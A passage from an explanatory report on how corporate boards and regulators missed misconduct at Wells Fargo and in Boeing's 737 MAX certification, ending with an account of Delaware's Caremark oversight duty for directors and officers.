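The next draft stated that the bank had dismissed about 1 per cent of regional bank employees for sales misconduct in 2013 and 2014. A lawyer questioned the basis for the figure, and someone deleted it during a conference call in which Community Bank staff and the legal team discussed it. All the participants Shearman & Sterling interviewed said they could not remember the discussion or the reason for the deletion. Based on the emails, the directors think the figure was most likely removed because Russ Anderson, with Tolstedt's backing, argued that it was unreliable. The head of internal investigations had defended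 it and supplied the counts of 1,229 and 1,293.

On 17 May, two days before the meeting, Stumpf wrote to Tim Sloan, another senior executive, that "only around 1% of our people" lost their jobs for gaming the system. He did not attend the meeting, and Loughlin was on holiday.

The general counsel opened the presentation, and then Tolstedt spoke. They told the committee that an investigation had begun in Southern California, expanded across the retail bank and led to 230 dismissals, about 70 per cent for changing customers' telephone numbers and 30 per cent for simulated funding. They blamed deliberate misconduct by individuals rather than sales goals or pay, and said the bank's controls had worked.

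The figure of 230 was correct but covered only one investigation. Treasury OIG's *Prior to 2015, OCC Missed Opportunities to Analyze and Address Inappropriate Sales* (2020), an audit of the bank's federal regulator, traces it to an investigation of simulated funding that began in September 2013. The first two rounds led to 35 and 21 dismissals, and an expanded search brought the total to 230 dismissals and resignations, about 9 per cent of the 2,522 people who lost their jobs over sales misconduct in 2013 and 2014.

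The investigation also set a high threshold for identifying offenders. The bank surveyed customers by telephone, and some employees entered false phone numbers so that it couldn't reach customers who might give a poor score. The Community Bank counted only employees who had done this at least 50 times in three months, or about four times a week. According to several witnesses, Hernandez vigorously questioned this threshold at the meeting.

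Several directors later said that the presentation had misled them. They left believing that the bank had dismissed 200 to 300 people, mostly in Southern California. The mistake about the region is harder to blame on the presenters, because the directors themselves said they were told that the investigation later covered the whole retail bank.

The directors also write that the committee had "expressly requested" the total for the Community Bank, but their step-by-step account doesn't show when. It records only Hernandez's request for broader context and Stumpf's guess about what the committee would want. If the members did ask, they had reason to notice that the total was missing. But 230 looked like an answer to their request, so it probably hid the gap better than a blank would have. Grossman's customers would have read a blank as bad news.

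### Another year without the total

After the meeting, management brought in outside consultants, and the board devoted most of its October 2015 meeting to sales practices. Tolstedt presented again, and Hernandez again thought she was minimising the problem. In December, Hernandez and Stephen Sanger, the lead independent director, told Stumpf over dinner that Tolstedt could no longer lead the division effectively.

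When directors set executives' pay in February 2016, they still believed that about 230 employees had been dismissed. Stumpf argued for treating everyone on his senior team alike, including Tolstedt. Several directors challenged him, but the pay committee accepted his recommendation.

In May 2016, the bank's chief ethics officer gave the audit committee a report with the correct annual figures. Members had asked for the ethics office to be more involved, so the count came from outside Tolstedt's division. The committee therefore knew about nearly 2,300 dismissals over two years when the bank settled with two federal regulators and the City Attorney four months later. Directors learned the total going back to 2011 from that September settlement.

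### The share of accounts that customers funded

One of the bank's own measures had shown signs of trouble for years. The Community Bank tracked the share of new checking and savings accounts in which the customer had deposited more than a trivial sum. That share fell from about 90 per cent in 2005 to below 80 per cent in 2012, so the share of empty or nearly empty accounts roughly doubled.

Every January the division ran a sales campaign with higher daily targets, and in every year from 2008 the January funding rate for new accounts was below the monthly average. Customers can have innocent reasons for leaving an account empty, but this pattern is hard to explain without the targets.

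This indicator has an advantage over the 93 per cent figure because nobody had selected it to make a case to the board. But the Community Bank had designed it, and from 2010 a rate below 85 per cent could reduce a district manager's incentive pay. In Arizona, the regional head advised a manager to stay just above the 87.5 per cent minimum because insisting on 100 per cent would reduce sales. Employees simulated funding partly to get round the measure. Since fake deposits raise the rate, the real decline up to 2012 was probably steeper than the recorded one.

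The directors' description of the board's papers mentions funding only as part of the report card. In 2012, a chart of the share of new accounts that had been funded would have given directors a reason to ask why more than one in five was empty. By April 2015, the same chart would have supported Tolstedt's position, because the share had been rising since 2013, and it later passed 95 per cent. The recovery was probably real, because suspected simulated funding was falling by April 2015.

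### What the bank's regulator did with the same reports

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, had much of the same information as the board and more power to investigate. In its *Lessons Learned Review of Supervision of Sales Practices at Wells Fargo* (2017), the OCC found that it had missed several opportunities from 2010 onwards.

In January 2010 its examiners asked Tolstedt about 700 whistleblower complaints of gaming. She replied that the bank received so many because its culture encouraged valid complaints, which it then investigated and dealt with. The review found no evidence that the examiners asked for an analysis or looked for the cause. They told Treasury OIG that the bank's solid reputation had given them confidence in its explanations.

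In 2013 the examiners planned to test complaints and study how the bank paid its sales staff. They received a slide presentation on pay and carried out only a "high-level" review, which they attributed to limited staff and the complexity of the division. In a January 2014 letter to the bank, they reported no features of the pay scheme that would encourage aggressive selling. By then, the *Los Angeles Times* had published both of its articles.

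When the OCC issued formal warnings about sales practices in 2015, it addressed one letter to Tolstedt and another, with five warnings, to Stumpf. Its policy was to send such warnings to the board or one of its committees, which could have given directors a source of information independent of management.

In a February 2020 agreement with the Department of Justice, Wells Fargo admitted that some of the Community Bank's leaders had also impeded the OCC's examinations in February and May 2015 by playing down the sales pressure and the scale of the problem. Russ Anderson had earlier been reluctant to describe sales practices frankly in slides for the bank's executives, because regulators could read the slides, and she preferred to describe the practices orally.

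### How far to trust the directors' account

The directors chose a four-member committee to run their investigation. According to the California State Assembly, one of the four was Hernandez, who chaired the Risk Committee and so helped investigate his own committee's work. Tolstedt and Bacon, two of the most important witnesses, declined to be interviewed.

Tolstedt's lawyers rejected the directors' attempt to blame her and said that a full and fair examination of the facts would lead to a different conclusion. In 2023, however, she pleaded guilty to obstructing the OCC's examination. She admitted that a May 2015 memorandum for the Risk Committee, which she knew would also go to the OCC, left out the statistics on dismissals and resignations. Her admission strongly supports the directors' account of the central event.

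The directors' account is weaker on what they could have known earlier. They acknowledge that audit committee papers mentioned gaming from at least 2002, and say that internal auditors' reports referred to sales practices in most quarters before 2014. The OCC found that since 2005 the board had regularly received reports in which sales misconduct accounted for the most hotline complaints and the most dismissals. If that is right, a director who read those reports closely would have known that something was wrong with sales, even without an annual total of dismissals.

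The directors say the board should have centralised risk management sooner, demanded more concrete plans from management and pressed Stumpf harder to replace Tolstedt. They do not list the year that passed between a presentation they found misleading and the correct count, which seems the most serious omission. By then board members distrusted Tolstedt and knew that the bank kept records of dismissals, and they could have asked the head of internal investigations for the total.

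Critics at the time were harsher. Bloxham (2017), in *Here's How Wells Fargo's Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers*, argued that the directors had largely ignored the board's central role. Institutional Shareholder Services, which advises investors on how to vote, recommended voting against 12 of the 15 directors (Fox Business, *Wells Claws Back $75 Million More From Ex-Executives*). In a statement (Wells Fargo, 2017), the board called this advice extreme and said the adviser had overlooked the board's active engagement and its changes to the bank's governance, and had not waited for the results of the investigation.

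Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee later concluded that the bank had failed to adopt even common industry practices in risk management. They also criticised the board for choosing an insider, Sloan, to succeed Stumpf in October 2016. Much of their criticism concerns the bank's failure to repair the damage after the scandal broke, so it is weaker evidence of what directors knew in 2015.

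In the board's favour, Hernandez repeatedly told management that its presentations were inadequate, and the board funded a large expansion of the risk staff. But a year of objections did not get the board the number of employees dismissed, which would have settled the argument.

### Penalties and the asset cap

The bank paid $185 million in the September 2016 settlements: $100 million to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, $50 million to Los Angeles and $35 million to the OCC. The directors cut or took back more than $180 million of senior executives' pay, including about $69 million from Stumpf and $66 million from Tolstedt. In January 2020 the OCC announced a settlement with Stumpf and brought charges against five other former executives. The charges included allegations that some of them had made false or misleading statements to the agency. The next month, the bank reached an agreement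 with the Justice Department as part of a $3 billion settlement. Tolstedt pleaded guilty in 2023 and was sentenced to three years' probation.

The Federal Reserve imposed the heaviest restriction in February 2018, when it barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017. In a letter to the board, the Federal Reserve (2018) told directors to improve the reporting they received from senior management. Between then and early 2025, the bank's large rivals increased their assets by 18.5 to 141.8 per cent, according to *Wells Fargo’s seven-year freeze sees rivals surge ahead*, while Wells Fargo's assets barely changed.

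Before lifting the cap, the regulator required the bank to improve its governance and risk management and complete an outside review of the changes. The review meant the regulator did not have to rely on management's own account. The Federal Reserve (2025) lifted the cap on 3 June 2025. After a second outside review, the Federal Reserve (2026) ended the rest of its enforcement action on 5 March 2026, more than eight years after imposing it.

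## How did Boeing's board and the FAA miss the danger in the 737 MAX?

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading. Boeing's directors had hardly asked about airplane safety, according to shareholders who later sued, whereas Wells Fargo's directors had complained for a year about what management told them. Boeing's regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), had asked about safety, but it relied on Boeing's own employees to do much of the checking.

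The evidence about the FAA comes mostly from official investigations. The longest is the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which drew on about 600,000 pages of records and two dozen interviews. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and the committee's Republicans called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*.

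The evidence about the board comes mostly from the shareholders' complaint. A Delaware judge assumed the complaint's allegations were true to decide whether the lawsuit could go ahead (Zurn, 2021, *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*). Boeing then settled, so the allegations were never tested at trial. The complaint quotes many of Boeing's emails and minutes, and these quotations are more reliable than the shareholders' descriptions of what people intended.

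### MCAS and its single sensor

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing had to mount them differently on the wing, so the nose tended to rise too far in some conditions. According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), Boeing added software called MCAS so that the plane would handle like its predecessors. MCAS brought the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, without any command from the pilots.

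MCAS relied on the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The MAX has two sensors for it, one on each side of the fuselage, but MCAS used only one at a time. Birds, lightning and ice can damage these sensors, and the shareholders counted more than 216 reports of failures to the FAA between 2004 and 2019. If the sensor wrongly showed the nose too high, MCAS pushed the nose down, and it could do so again after the pilots corrected the plane.

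Suppose a sensor fails once in 100,000 flights. If MCAS had compared both sensors and switched itself off when they disagreed, both would have had to fail on the same flight to trigger it wrongly. That would happen once in ten billion flights if the failures were independent. When the FAA (2021) reviewed Boeing's corrected design, it listed the reliance on a single sensor as the first safety issue and MCAS's repeated commands as the second.

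The day before the first crash, a mechanic in Indonesia replaced a sensor on a Lion Air MAX. On the next flight MCAS activated wrongly, and an off-duty pilot travelling in the cockpit told the crew how to cut the electrical power to the stabiliser. They landed safely in Jakarta. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but didn't mention that the crew had used the cut-out switches. Even if every entry was accurate, the next crew lacked the fact they most needed. They countered MCAS more than 20 times before the plane hit the sea with 189 people on board.

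### Boeing employees working for the FAA

The FAA delegates certification work to Boeing employees called "authorised representatives". They know the aircraft far better than most officials could, but they still work for Boeing. In a 2016 survey by Boeing, 39 per cent of respondents perceived "undue pressure", and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

The committee's staff documented a June 2013 meeting at which Boeing employees discussed how to describe MCAS. According to the minutes, presenting it as "a new function" might bring "a greater certification and training impact". They decided to describe it as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing system that also moved the stabiliser, and an authorised representative agreed. The staff found no evidence that the representative told the FAA about the reasoning. The two systems were related, so the description wasn't plainly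 false, but it gave an official skimming a list of changes less reason to stop at it. The label "False Statement" had a similar effect in Wells Fargo's fraud statistics.

In December 2015, an authorised representative asked whether MCAS was "vulnerable to single AOA [angle of attack] sensor failures". After a test flight in June 2016, a representative raised concerns about faulty sensor readings and about whether pilots could cope with repeated activation. Colleagues, particularly Boeing's test pilots, discounted the concerns, and the representative did not pass them on to the FAA. In both of the later crashes, faulty sensor readings activated MCAS repeatedly and the pilots could not cope.

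The FAA could have found out more for itself. After the second crash, it commissioned a review by 28 specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, under an independent chairman. The panel found "an inadequate number of FAA specialists" working on the new design (Insurance Journal, 2019). The panel also thought the agency knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's proposals properly (AIN, *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report*, 2019). The House staff also found that FAA offices failed to share information with one another.

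The investigators disagree somewhat about how to fix the problem. The House staff called the delegation "excessive". *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by the international Joint Authorities Technical Review, takes no position on whether delegation is desirable and focuses on whether its bureaucracy stifles communication. Letting engineers speak directly to officials would be cheaper than hiring officials to redo their work. But it would help only if engineers felt free to bring up bad news, and the 2016 survey suggests that many did not.

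The panel itself relied partly on the people it was reviewing. Boeing and FAA staff briefed its members, who also spent two weeks going through certification records that Boeing held. The committee's staff, by contrast, also heard from numerous whistleblowers, which may be one reason its account is harsher.

### A safety assessment of an earlier design

In the original design, MCAS activated only when the plane had both a high angle of attack and a high G-force, as in a sharp turn at speed. In March 2016 Boeing changed the software so that MCAS could also act at low speed, where it moved the stabiliser further. MCAS no longer needed the G-force reading, so a single faulty sensor could set it off.

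The shareholders allege that the safety assessment Boeing sent the FAA in 2014 left out the possibility that MCAS could activate repeatedly, that Boeing concluded the system was not "safety-critical", and that it never updated the assessment after the redesign. Official findings support much of this. The House staff cite a December 2018 briefing in which Boeing acknowledged to the FAA that it had not re-evaluated its failure analyses after the redesign. In *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (February 2021), the Department of Transportation's inspector general, an internal watchdog, found that the FAA did not completely understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

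Even if the 2014 assessment described MCAS fairly at the time, it could have misled the FAA two years later because the software had changed. The panel's chairman said MCAS had grown from "a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system", and asked whether poor communication was part of the reason nobody dealt with the consequences.

Information also got lost inside Boeing. Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer and one of the two executives who approved the redesign, told the House staff that he had not known that MCAS used one sensor or could activate repeatedly. He had relied on the advice of engineers who did not formally report to him: "none of them worked for me but all of them worked for me." In Dye's model he would be the uninformed manager, whose silence reveals nothing. If the FAA or the board had asked him in 2016 whether MCAS was safe, he could have reassured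 them in good faith.

A long-standing rule also limited what the FAA examined. Because the MAX was the twelfth variant of an aircraft that the agency first certified in 1967, Boeing had to assess only the parts that had changed and the areas those changes affected. The international panel concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed this rule, and that it worked for separate changes. But the rule did not require anyone to analyse how all the changes interacted across the whole aircraft.

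### Four seconds or ten

In November 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a flight simulator and described the result as "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumed that pilots would respond to this kind of problem within four seconds.

How dangerous a sensor failure looked depended on how quickly Boeing assumed pilots would respond. The shareholders allege that Boeing's analysts found that MCAS could cause a catastrophe if the pilot took longer than ten seconds to respond, but assumed a response within four and so concluded that a hazardous outcome was almost inconceivable. The engineer at the heater company did something similar by placing the curtain a metre away.

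If one sensor fails in every 100,000 flights, as in the earlier illustration, and one crew in a hundred responds too slowly, MCAS causes a crash once in ten million flights. If one crew in ten responds too slowly, it causes a crash once in a million flights. The international panel put the worldwide rate of fatal airliner crashes, from all causes, at one in every 2.5 to 3 million flights. In the second case, MCAS alone would cause crashes more often than all causes combined do on an average airliner.

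One pilot in one simulator session is weak evidence of how crews respond, and Boeing did not invent the four-second figure. But Boeing's engineers included the ten-second result in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, and at least four authorised representatives knew of it. The House staff found no evidence that any of them told the FAA, and Boeing said it had not been required to share the documents. The international panel later recommended that the FAA re-examine its assumptions about pilots' reactions, because one failure can set off several alarms at once and startle the crew.

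The problem continued after certification. According to staff of the Senate Commerce Committee, Boeing inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests of pilots' reaction times when the agency was deciding whether to let the MAX fly again.

### What pilots would have to learn

Boeing had a strong financial reason to hide MCAS. It wanted the FAA to rule that pilots who flew the previous 737 could learn the MAX on a computer, without expensive simulator training. Its contract with Southwest Airlines promised a discount of at least $1 million per plane if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest had ordered 200 planes and had an option on 191 more, so the requirement would have cost Boeing at least $200 million on this contract alone, and nearly $400 million if Southwest bought all the optional planes.

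Mark Forkner, the MAX's chief technical pilot, handled training matters with the FAA. On 30 March 2016, hours after his superiors approved a more powerful MCAS, he asked the agency to let Boeing remove MCAS from the flight crew's operations manual. The officials who agreed did not learn of the more powerful design until after the Lion Air crash. The House staff say it is unclear whether anyone at Boeing coordinated the approval and the request.

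The shareholders also allege that Boeing's misrepresentations led the FAA to delete all information about MCAS from the final version of its report on the training MAX pilots would need, published in July 2017. In November 2016, Forkner had texted a colleague that MCAS was "running rampant" in a simulator at low speed, and that he had therefore "lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". According to the complaint, he still urged the FAA to leave MCAS out of the report, arguing that it operated outside normal flying conditions, and later boasted of using "jedi mind tricks" on the agency.

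Pilots also lacked a working alert meant to warn them when the two sensors disagreed. The FAA-approved design included it, but a software error had tied it to an optional display, so it did not work on more than 80 per cent of MAX planes. Boeing identified the problem in August 2017, planned to fix it in 2020, and drafted a notice to airlines that it never sent. By the time of the Lion Air crash, it had delivered about 200 planes with the fault. An acting head of the FAA later said that safety rules had not required the alert, but that it had to work once Boeing included it in the design. The alert would have pointed pilots to the sensor, though it would not have told them about MCAS.

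| What people at Boeing knew | From when | When the FAA learned it | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A test pilot took more than ten seconds, with a "catastrophic" result | November 2012 | No record that Boeing told the FAA; public by October 2019 | House staff's finding |
| MCAS could now act at low speed | March 2016 | After the Lion Air crash (officials who approved the manual) | House staff's finding |
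| The sensor alert did not work on most planes | August 2017 | After the Lion Air crash | House staff's finding |
| Forkner had texted that he "lied to the regulators (unknowingly)" | Early 2019 (chief executive and general counsel) | October 2019 | Shareholders' allegation |

### A compliant aircraft

Boeing and the FAA both suggested that they had followed the rules in certifying the MAX. After the Lion Air crash, Boeing argued that MCAS did not affect pilots' knowledge or flight safety, and that its reasons for leaving the system out of the training material were still valid.

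Boeing and the FAA seem to have largely followed the rules. The House staff accept that Boeing did not have to share the ten-second result, and that authorised representatives did not always break an FAA rule when they failed to tell the agency something. The inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA had followed established processes, according to AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues*, but that limits in FAA guidance had still led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. The international panel warned that as aircraft grow more complex, compliance with every rule "does not necessarily ensure safety".

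This defence has limits, because Boeing delivered planes whose alert did not match the approved design, and PBS's *Regulators fault both Boeing, FAA in certifying 737 MAX* (2019) reports that the international panel found Boeing had withheld key information from pilots and regulators. But where Boeing did comply, an official who checked its file against the rules would have found nothing wrong. It would have been better to start by asking what happens if the sensor fails, and then to request every relevant test.

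### What the board asked to see

The shareholders' account begins in August 2011, when Boeing's directors approved the MAX. Three people who attended the meeting said that no director asked whether larger engines might affect safety. The directors asked about engine options, the schedule and penalties in customer contracts, then gave the chief executive full authority over the design without requiring him to come back to them.

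Boeing's board had five standing committees, and none of their charters mentioned airplane safety. The audit committee dealt with risk, but the shareholders allege that it never discussed the MAX's safety between the start of development and the grounding. Each year it reviewed a list of the company's top risks, which focused on production and finance. Safety presentations to directors were usually about workplace injuries. A director who retired in 2011 said that the board "doesn't have any tools to oversee" safety.

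Boeing had an internal Safety Review Board that handled employees' concerns about its planes. It consisted of middle managers, such as the chief pilot and the chief project engineer, and had no way to report to the directors. The shareholders say that some employees' complaints reached senior executives but none reached the directors.

One warning came from Ed Pierson, a senior supervisor at the MAX factory near Seattle. In June 2018 he emailed the head of the 737 programme that "all my internal warning bells are going off" and that he would hesitate to put his family on a Boeing plane. When they met five weeks later, Pierson said the military would stop production over such problems. By his account, the programme head replied that the military was not a profit-making organisation.

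His email would have alarmed any director who read it, but it was about overworked staff and production quality, not MCAS. The warnings about MCAS were in engineers' emails and test documents, and the complaint does not show that the Safety Review Board had them. Even if that body had reported directly to the directors, they might not have learned of the problem with MCAS. A board committee responsible for safety would have had a better chance, because it could have asked which new systems could bring the plane down and what would happen if each one failed.

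The directors also had earlier reasons to ask about safety. In 2013 the FAA grounded another Boeing airliner, the 787, after battery fires. According to the complaint, federal accident investigators found that Boeing had made unfounded claims about the battery in its safety assessments, and in 2014 they told the company to improve how it prepared such assessments for new technology. In December 2015 Boeing agreed to pay $12 million to settle a group of FAA enforcement cases. Neither the battery problem nor the enforcement cases involved MCAS, but the 787 finding concerned the same type of document that later proved flawed on the MAX.

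### Messages to the board after the Lion Air crash

Dennis Muilenburg, Boeing's chief executive and chairman, first wrote to the directors about the crash on 5 November 2018, a week after it happened. In half a page, he told them who was investigating, passed on an Indonesian official's statement about a damaged airspeed indicator, and wrote, "We believe the 737 MAX fleet is safe." He did not mention MCAS, although Boeing had begun revising it within days of the recovery of the plane's black box.

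The next day Boeing sent airlines a bulletin on what to do if the sensor failed, and on 7 November the FAA issued an emergency order. Neither document mentioned MCAS. The FAA had deleted a reference to it from a draft of its order. Boeing described the system to airlines on 10 November, after some of them had asked.

On 12 November the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Boeing had withheld information about MCAS from airlines and pilots. Arthur Collins, a director, sent Muilenburg a news summary the next day and wrote that he was sure Muilenburg would brief the board on it. David Calhoun, the lead director, advised him to contact the board. Muilenburg wrote to the directors that day, calling the article "categorically false" and blaming the Lion Air crew.

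The directors now had an independent source that contradicted their chief executive, and they could have checked it by asking Boeing's chief engineer what the manuals contained. Instead, they were invited to an "optional" call on 23 November, for which no minutes exist. The executives' talking points for the call included an explanation of MCAS and a planned software change, but also a denial that Boeing had intentionally withheld anything and a statement that the acting head of the FAA understood MCAS and believed the MAX was safe.

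That last point probably reassured the board, since a director could reasonably assume that the FAA had investigated independently. But the FAA had learned about MCAS largely from Boeing and had formed its opinion with the help of Boeing's analysis.

The full board first met formally about the crash in mid-December. Over two days it set aside five minutes for eight "watch items", one of which concerned delays to MAX deliveries, and another five for a legal memo that covered Lion Air among other matters. Waiting for accident investigators is fairly common, but the MAX fleet was still flying when the directors decided on 25 February 2019 to put off any investigation of their own, possibly until the regulators had finished theirs.

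In December the FAA had estimated that, without a fix to MCAS, the fleet could suffer 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, killing more than 2,900 people. The shareholders say that the agency and Boeing had both reached similarly serious conclusions soon after the crash. The FAA let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and said repeatedly that it lacked the data to justify grounding them. A year later, the agency's head of aviation safety told the House staff that he was not familiar with the details of the estimate. Boeing's control over what the FAA saw was no longer the main difficulty at this stage, because the agency had its own estimate and did not act on it.

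On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed, killing all 157 people on board. MCAS had activated four times. Two days later, as other countries grounded the plane, Muilenburg assured the directors that the groundings were due to "public/political pressure, not ... any new facts". The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March, after every other major regulator had done so.

Two days after that, Collins suggested devoting a whole board meeting to quality. He recalled opening every board meeting at the medical-device company Medtronic with product safety, before financial results. He also wrote that he had not lost confidence in management. In late April the board spent about two and a quarter hours on the MAX, and according to the shareholders it critically examined MCAS for the first time. In August it set up a permanent committee on aerospace safety.

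### The criminal case

In January 2021 Boeing settled a criminal charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA by signing a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors would drop the charge if the company met certain conditions. Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the agency about MCAS. It agreed to pay just over $2.5 billion, most of it compensation, with $1.77 billion for airlines and $500 million for the relatives of people who died. The criminal penalty was $243.6 million. Prosecutors also said that Boeing had frustrated their investigation for its first six months.

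Forkner was the only person prosecutors charged. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the redesign and that he was a scapegoat. In March 2022 a federal jury in Texas acquitted him. Boeing's admission still stands, but a company negotiating a settlement has reasons to accept an account that centres on two pilots. The House staff's evidence points to much wider responsibility, from the engineers who knew about the ten-second test to the executives who approved the redesign.

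The case reopened after a panel blew out of another MAX in flight in January 2024. The Justice Department decided that Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement by failing to run an adequate compliance programme. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the deal in December 2024. In May 2025 the two sides signed a non-prosecution agreement under which Boeing would pay or invest about $1.1 billion. The judge criticised this agreement for not securing enough accountability but dismissed the charge that November, leaving Boeing with no criminal conviction over the MAX.

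### Certification since 2020

Congress changed parts of the oversight system in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can change a plane's flight path without a command from the crew, explain how it can fail, and report later changes to it. They must also disclose failures they expect to have hazardous or catastrophic results. These rules would have covered MCAS, its redesign and probably the ten-second test.

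The act also requires the FAA to review a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will behave before it delegates certain safety findings. The FAA must individually approve the manufacturer's employees who act on its behalf, and managers who interfere with them can face penalties. A manufacturer still can't report a potentially catastrophic failure unless it recognises the danger, so an engineer who sincerely assumes that pilots will respond in four seconds may disclose little. The review is meant to catch such mistaken assumptions, but the FAA needs enough specialists to question them.

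Congress kept delegated certification and did not limit how much work the FAA can delegate. In 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's authority for three years. Knowing the proportion of work that the agency delegates would not help much, because a routine finding about cabin fittings counts the same as one about flight controls. It would be more useful to know who reviews the new systems that can crash the plane.

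In 2021, the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General said it was unclear whether the FAA's oversight could identify future high-risk problems at Boeing. It made 14 recommendations, all of which the FAA accepted, but the auditors wrote that "much work remains" (quoted in Gates, 2021, *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform*).

Checking each finished plane is a separate job from approving the design. In 2019 the FAA took back from Boeing the task of certifying individual MAX planes as fit to fly. In September 2025 it began letting Boeing do this again in alternate weeks. A year earlier, the DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) judged the agency's oversight of Boeing's factories "not effective". One weakness, according to AIN's *DOT IG* (2024), was that the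 FAA was not using data to decide which parts of Boeing's production to audit.

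## What does Delaware law require a board to know?

Boeing is a Delaware company, so when its shareholders sued over the 737 MAX crashes, the case went to the state's Court of Chancery, which hears corporate disputes. In 2021 a judge there, Zurn, let the main claim against the directors proceed. In August 2026 she dismissed a similar claim over a panel that blew out of another MAX in 2024, largely because by then the board was discussing safety at every meeting and receiving many reports about it. Whether those reports gave directors an adequate picture of the factory had little bearing on her decision.

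### Why most oversight claims fail at the start

Shareholders who think directors have harmed the company can bring a derivative suit, which is a lawsuit on the company's behalf. Because the claim belongs to the company, any money recovered goes to the company, and the board normally decides whether to sue. The shareholders must therefore either ask the board to sue or give specific reasons why asking would be futile.

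Shareholders who ask a board to bring an oversight claim are asking the directors to sue themselves. Delaware courts do not treat that alone as a reason to let shareholders sue for the company without asking the board first, since shareholders could then take over any claim by naming the whole board as defendants. Shareholders usually have to show that a majority of the directors face a "substantial likelihood of liability", and the judge considers each director separately. In the first Boeing case, the shareholders tried to show this for nine of the twelve directors.

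Directors usually do not have to pay damages for carelessness, because Delaware allows a company's charter to exempt them and most large companies' charters do. The exemption cannot cover bad faith, so shareholders who sue need facts suggesting that the directors knew they were neglecting their duty. Even gross negligence, which Delaware courts treat as close to recklessness, is not enough, as Zurn (2026) explained in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*. The shareholders need these facts before they can question anyone under oath.

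If a complaint gets past this stage, the shareholders can demand documents and testimony, and many companies prefer to settle. The early ruling is therefore often the only one, and it rests on unproven allegations.

### How the duty grew

In a 1963 case about Allis-Chalmers, a manufacturer whose employees had broken antitrust law, the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors could rely on their subordinates' honesty. Without cause for suspicion, they had no duty to run "a corporate system of espionage". Taken literally, this protected directors from liability even if they were unaware of wrongdoing only because nobody had told them about it.

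Allen (1996) rejected that reading in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation*. Caremark was a health-care company with about 7,000 employees and ninety branches. It had contracts that paid doctors, some of whom referred patients to it, and the resulting criminal and civil cases cost it about $250 million. Allen, then the head of the Court of Chancery, thought directors could still assume that employees were honest unless they had grounds to suspect otherwise. But he held that directors must also try in good faith to make sure the company has a reporting system good enough to bring them important information routinely. He left the level of detail to their business judgement and accepted that directors might "sometimes be misled" under any sensible system.

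Caremark, the case that gave this duty its name, shows how little it requires of directors. Allen set out the duty while approving a settlement that required some changes in the company's practices and no money from its directors. He thought the shareholders would probably have lost. Lawyers had told the board that the contracts were legal, the outside auditor had found no material weakness in the company's controls, and Allen saw no evidence that the board was unreasonable to rely on either of them. He called the shareholders' theory "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win.

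The Delaware Supreme Court adopted the duty in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006) and fixed its limits. Shareholders of AmSouth, a bank, sued its directors after it paid $50 million in penalties for failing to report suspicious transactions. Under the court's test, directors are liable if they "utterly failed" to set up any reporting system, or if they set one up and then "consciously failed to monitor" it, for example by ignoring warnings. Lawyers call these two grounds prong one and prong two. Both require that the directors knew they were not doing their job. AmSouth's directors had a reporting system, and the claim failed.

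A no-system claim survived a motion to dismiss in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. The shareholders alleged that the board had no food-safety committee, no schedule for discussing food safety and no requirement that management report on it, and that the minutes recorded no regular discussion of it. The Delaware Supreme Court did not accept the company's nominal compliance with food regulations as a sign that the board was monitoring food safety. The court expected more rigorous oversight because food safety was mission-critical at Blue Bell.

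The shareholders also alleged that management gave Blue Bell's board favourable information about food safety and withheld important reports that presented a very different picture. The court counted this omission against the directors because it suggested that they had never set up a proper system, not because they were answerable for the omission itself.

### The officers who write the reports

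In January 2023 the Court of Chancery held that officers, like directors, owe a duty of oversight. The case involved allegations that McDonald's former head of human resources had ignored sexual harassment at the company and committed some himself. An officer must deal with warnings in his own area and report serious ones to his superiors or the board. A chief executive's area is the whole company. That March the court dismissed the claim against the McDonald's directors because they had responded to the warnings they received. It treated their choice of response as a business decision that courts should presume directors make in good faith.

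The officers' duty is the closest this body of law comes to regulating the people who write the board pack. But shareholders have difficulty enforcing it because the board decides whether the company sues its officers. In both Boeing cases, shareholders sued officers as well as directors, and Zurn dismissed the claims against the officers because she thought the board could decide for itself whether to bring them. Directors can sue an executive who misled them on the company's behalf, but they may not want to reveal what they missed.

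*Giuliano v. Grenfell-Gardner*, a 2025 case, avoided this difficulty because the company itself was suing. Teligent, a maker of generic drugs, had gone bankrupt, and its court-appointed administrator took over a shareholder's lawsuit. The administrator did not have to show that asking the board to sue would be futile, and he had every internal email (McCormick, 2025).

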